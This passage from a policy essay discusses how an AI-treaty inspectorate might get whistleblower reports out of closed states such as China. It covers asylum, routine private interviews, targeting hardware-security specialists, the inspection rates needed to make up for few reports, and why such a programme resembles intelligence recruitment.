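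A bargain might still be possible if China feared what American laboratories were building more than it feared the inspectors. China would want something in return for giving up secrecy. A veto over the inspectorate's public messages, like the one in Portnoy's plan, might reassure China, but China could also use it to stop researchers from learning what the treaty forbids.

### Asylum, offices and private meetings

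Asylum would help only people who could leave. In June 1989 the Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing. They were safe there but could not leave China until the government let them go a year later. An inspectorate's office might protect an informant in the same way, if the treaty gave it the legal status of an embassy. It could not shelter relatives who stayed at home, and fear for them may keep people silent.

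A treaty could make escape a little easier by guaranteeing AI researchers the right to travel abroad with their families. A cheating government would probably find excuses to keep its most important staff at home. But other countries could see that a group of well-known researchers had stopped attending conferences, which would give the inspectorate a reason to ask about them.

Walk-in offices and online channels would mainly serve people the police don't watch closely, such as electricians and suppliers. These people may know less than the researchers, but teaching a thousand of them to recognize undeclared chips would raise the chance of a report about as much as making 200 frightened researchers six times as likely to report, and it may be easier.

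Routine private meetings for all relevant staff are the most promising way to reach researchers, because attending would not single anyone out. Baker and colleagues point out that such meetings need the monitored government's cooperation. They also suggest looking for certain experts outside the suspected project. For example, a government would need hardware security specialists to defeat security features built into AI chips. One researcher they interviewed estimated that the United States had only 100 to 200 of these specialists, students included, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. An inspectorate could find most of the leading specialists from their publications and offer each a private conversation.

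Experts disagree about how well any of this would work against a determined government. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful than Scher and Thiergart, who had the United States and China in mind. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary of Harack and colleagues' report, a government could intimidate potential whistleblowers, choose loyal ones or control what they learn, which limits the value of such programmes in national security. The Iraqi interviews support these doubts, although the inspectors there asked selected people to come forward rather than routinely interviewing everyone.

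### More inspection to make up the difference

Melman's answer for the Soviet Union was to rely on inspectors, and the formula can be used to estimate how effective they would have to be. This estimate assumes that inspectors' chance of finding a violation doesn't depend on whether anyone reports it. In a closed society where the chance of a report is only 10 per cent, inspectors would need an 85 per cent chance of finding the violation themselves to match the open society's 87 per cent. If better protection raised the chance of a report to 45 per cent, they would still need a 76 per cent chance.

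Inspectors might be able to replace informants at large data centres. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras with existing technology, and that physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet. They also propose limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. For example, 128 chips could work closely together and serve customers, but couldn't efficiently join a much larger training run. The limit would do little to stop AI agents from doing research, because it is designed to let finished models run. Inspectors are therefore least able to replace informants in detecting this research, which is also the hardest work to see.

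Extra inspections in China would also raise the question of equal treatment. A treaty could avoid naming countries by tying the extra inspections to conduct. Any state that tampered with test letters, kept staff away from private meetings or stopped researchers from travelling would have to accept more than the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows. An open society could easily avoid this penalty, but a closed one would have to let its people talk to the inspectorate, which it might refuse to do even if it was complying with the treaty.

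### Why it looks like recruiting spies

An inspectorate that offered Chinese engineers a secure channel, money and a new life abroad would be making much the same offer as a foreign intelligence service. In October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely, including through the Tor network, and in 2025 it released recruitment videos aimed at Chinese officials. A Chinese prosecutor could easily present the inspectorate as another such scheme. Governments also have reason to suspect inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military.

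Baker and colleagues argue that governments may accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate because, unlike spying, it works with their consent and within agreed limits. This distinction should help a government that wants the treaty to succeed. It would be more convincing if the inspectorate paid the same rewards in every country, employed nobody on loan from an intelligence service, and discarded information unrelated to the treaty. MIRI's draft would make the distinction harder to maintain by having one division handle both individuals' reports and governments' intelligence.

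The inspectorate would differ most clearly from an intelligence service in what it asked people to do. An intelligence officer persuades a source to stay in place and keep supplying secrets, whereas an inspectorate could accept what an informant already knew, tell her how to reach safety, and refuse to send her back for documents. This would make her a witness rather than an agent, though the inspectorate would receive weaker evidence and have to confirm more of it by inspection.
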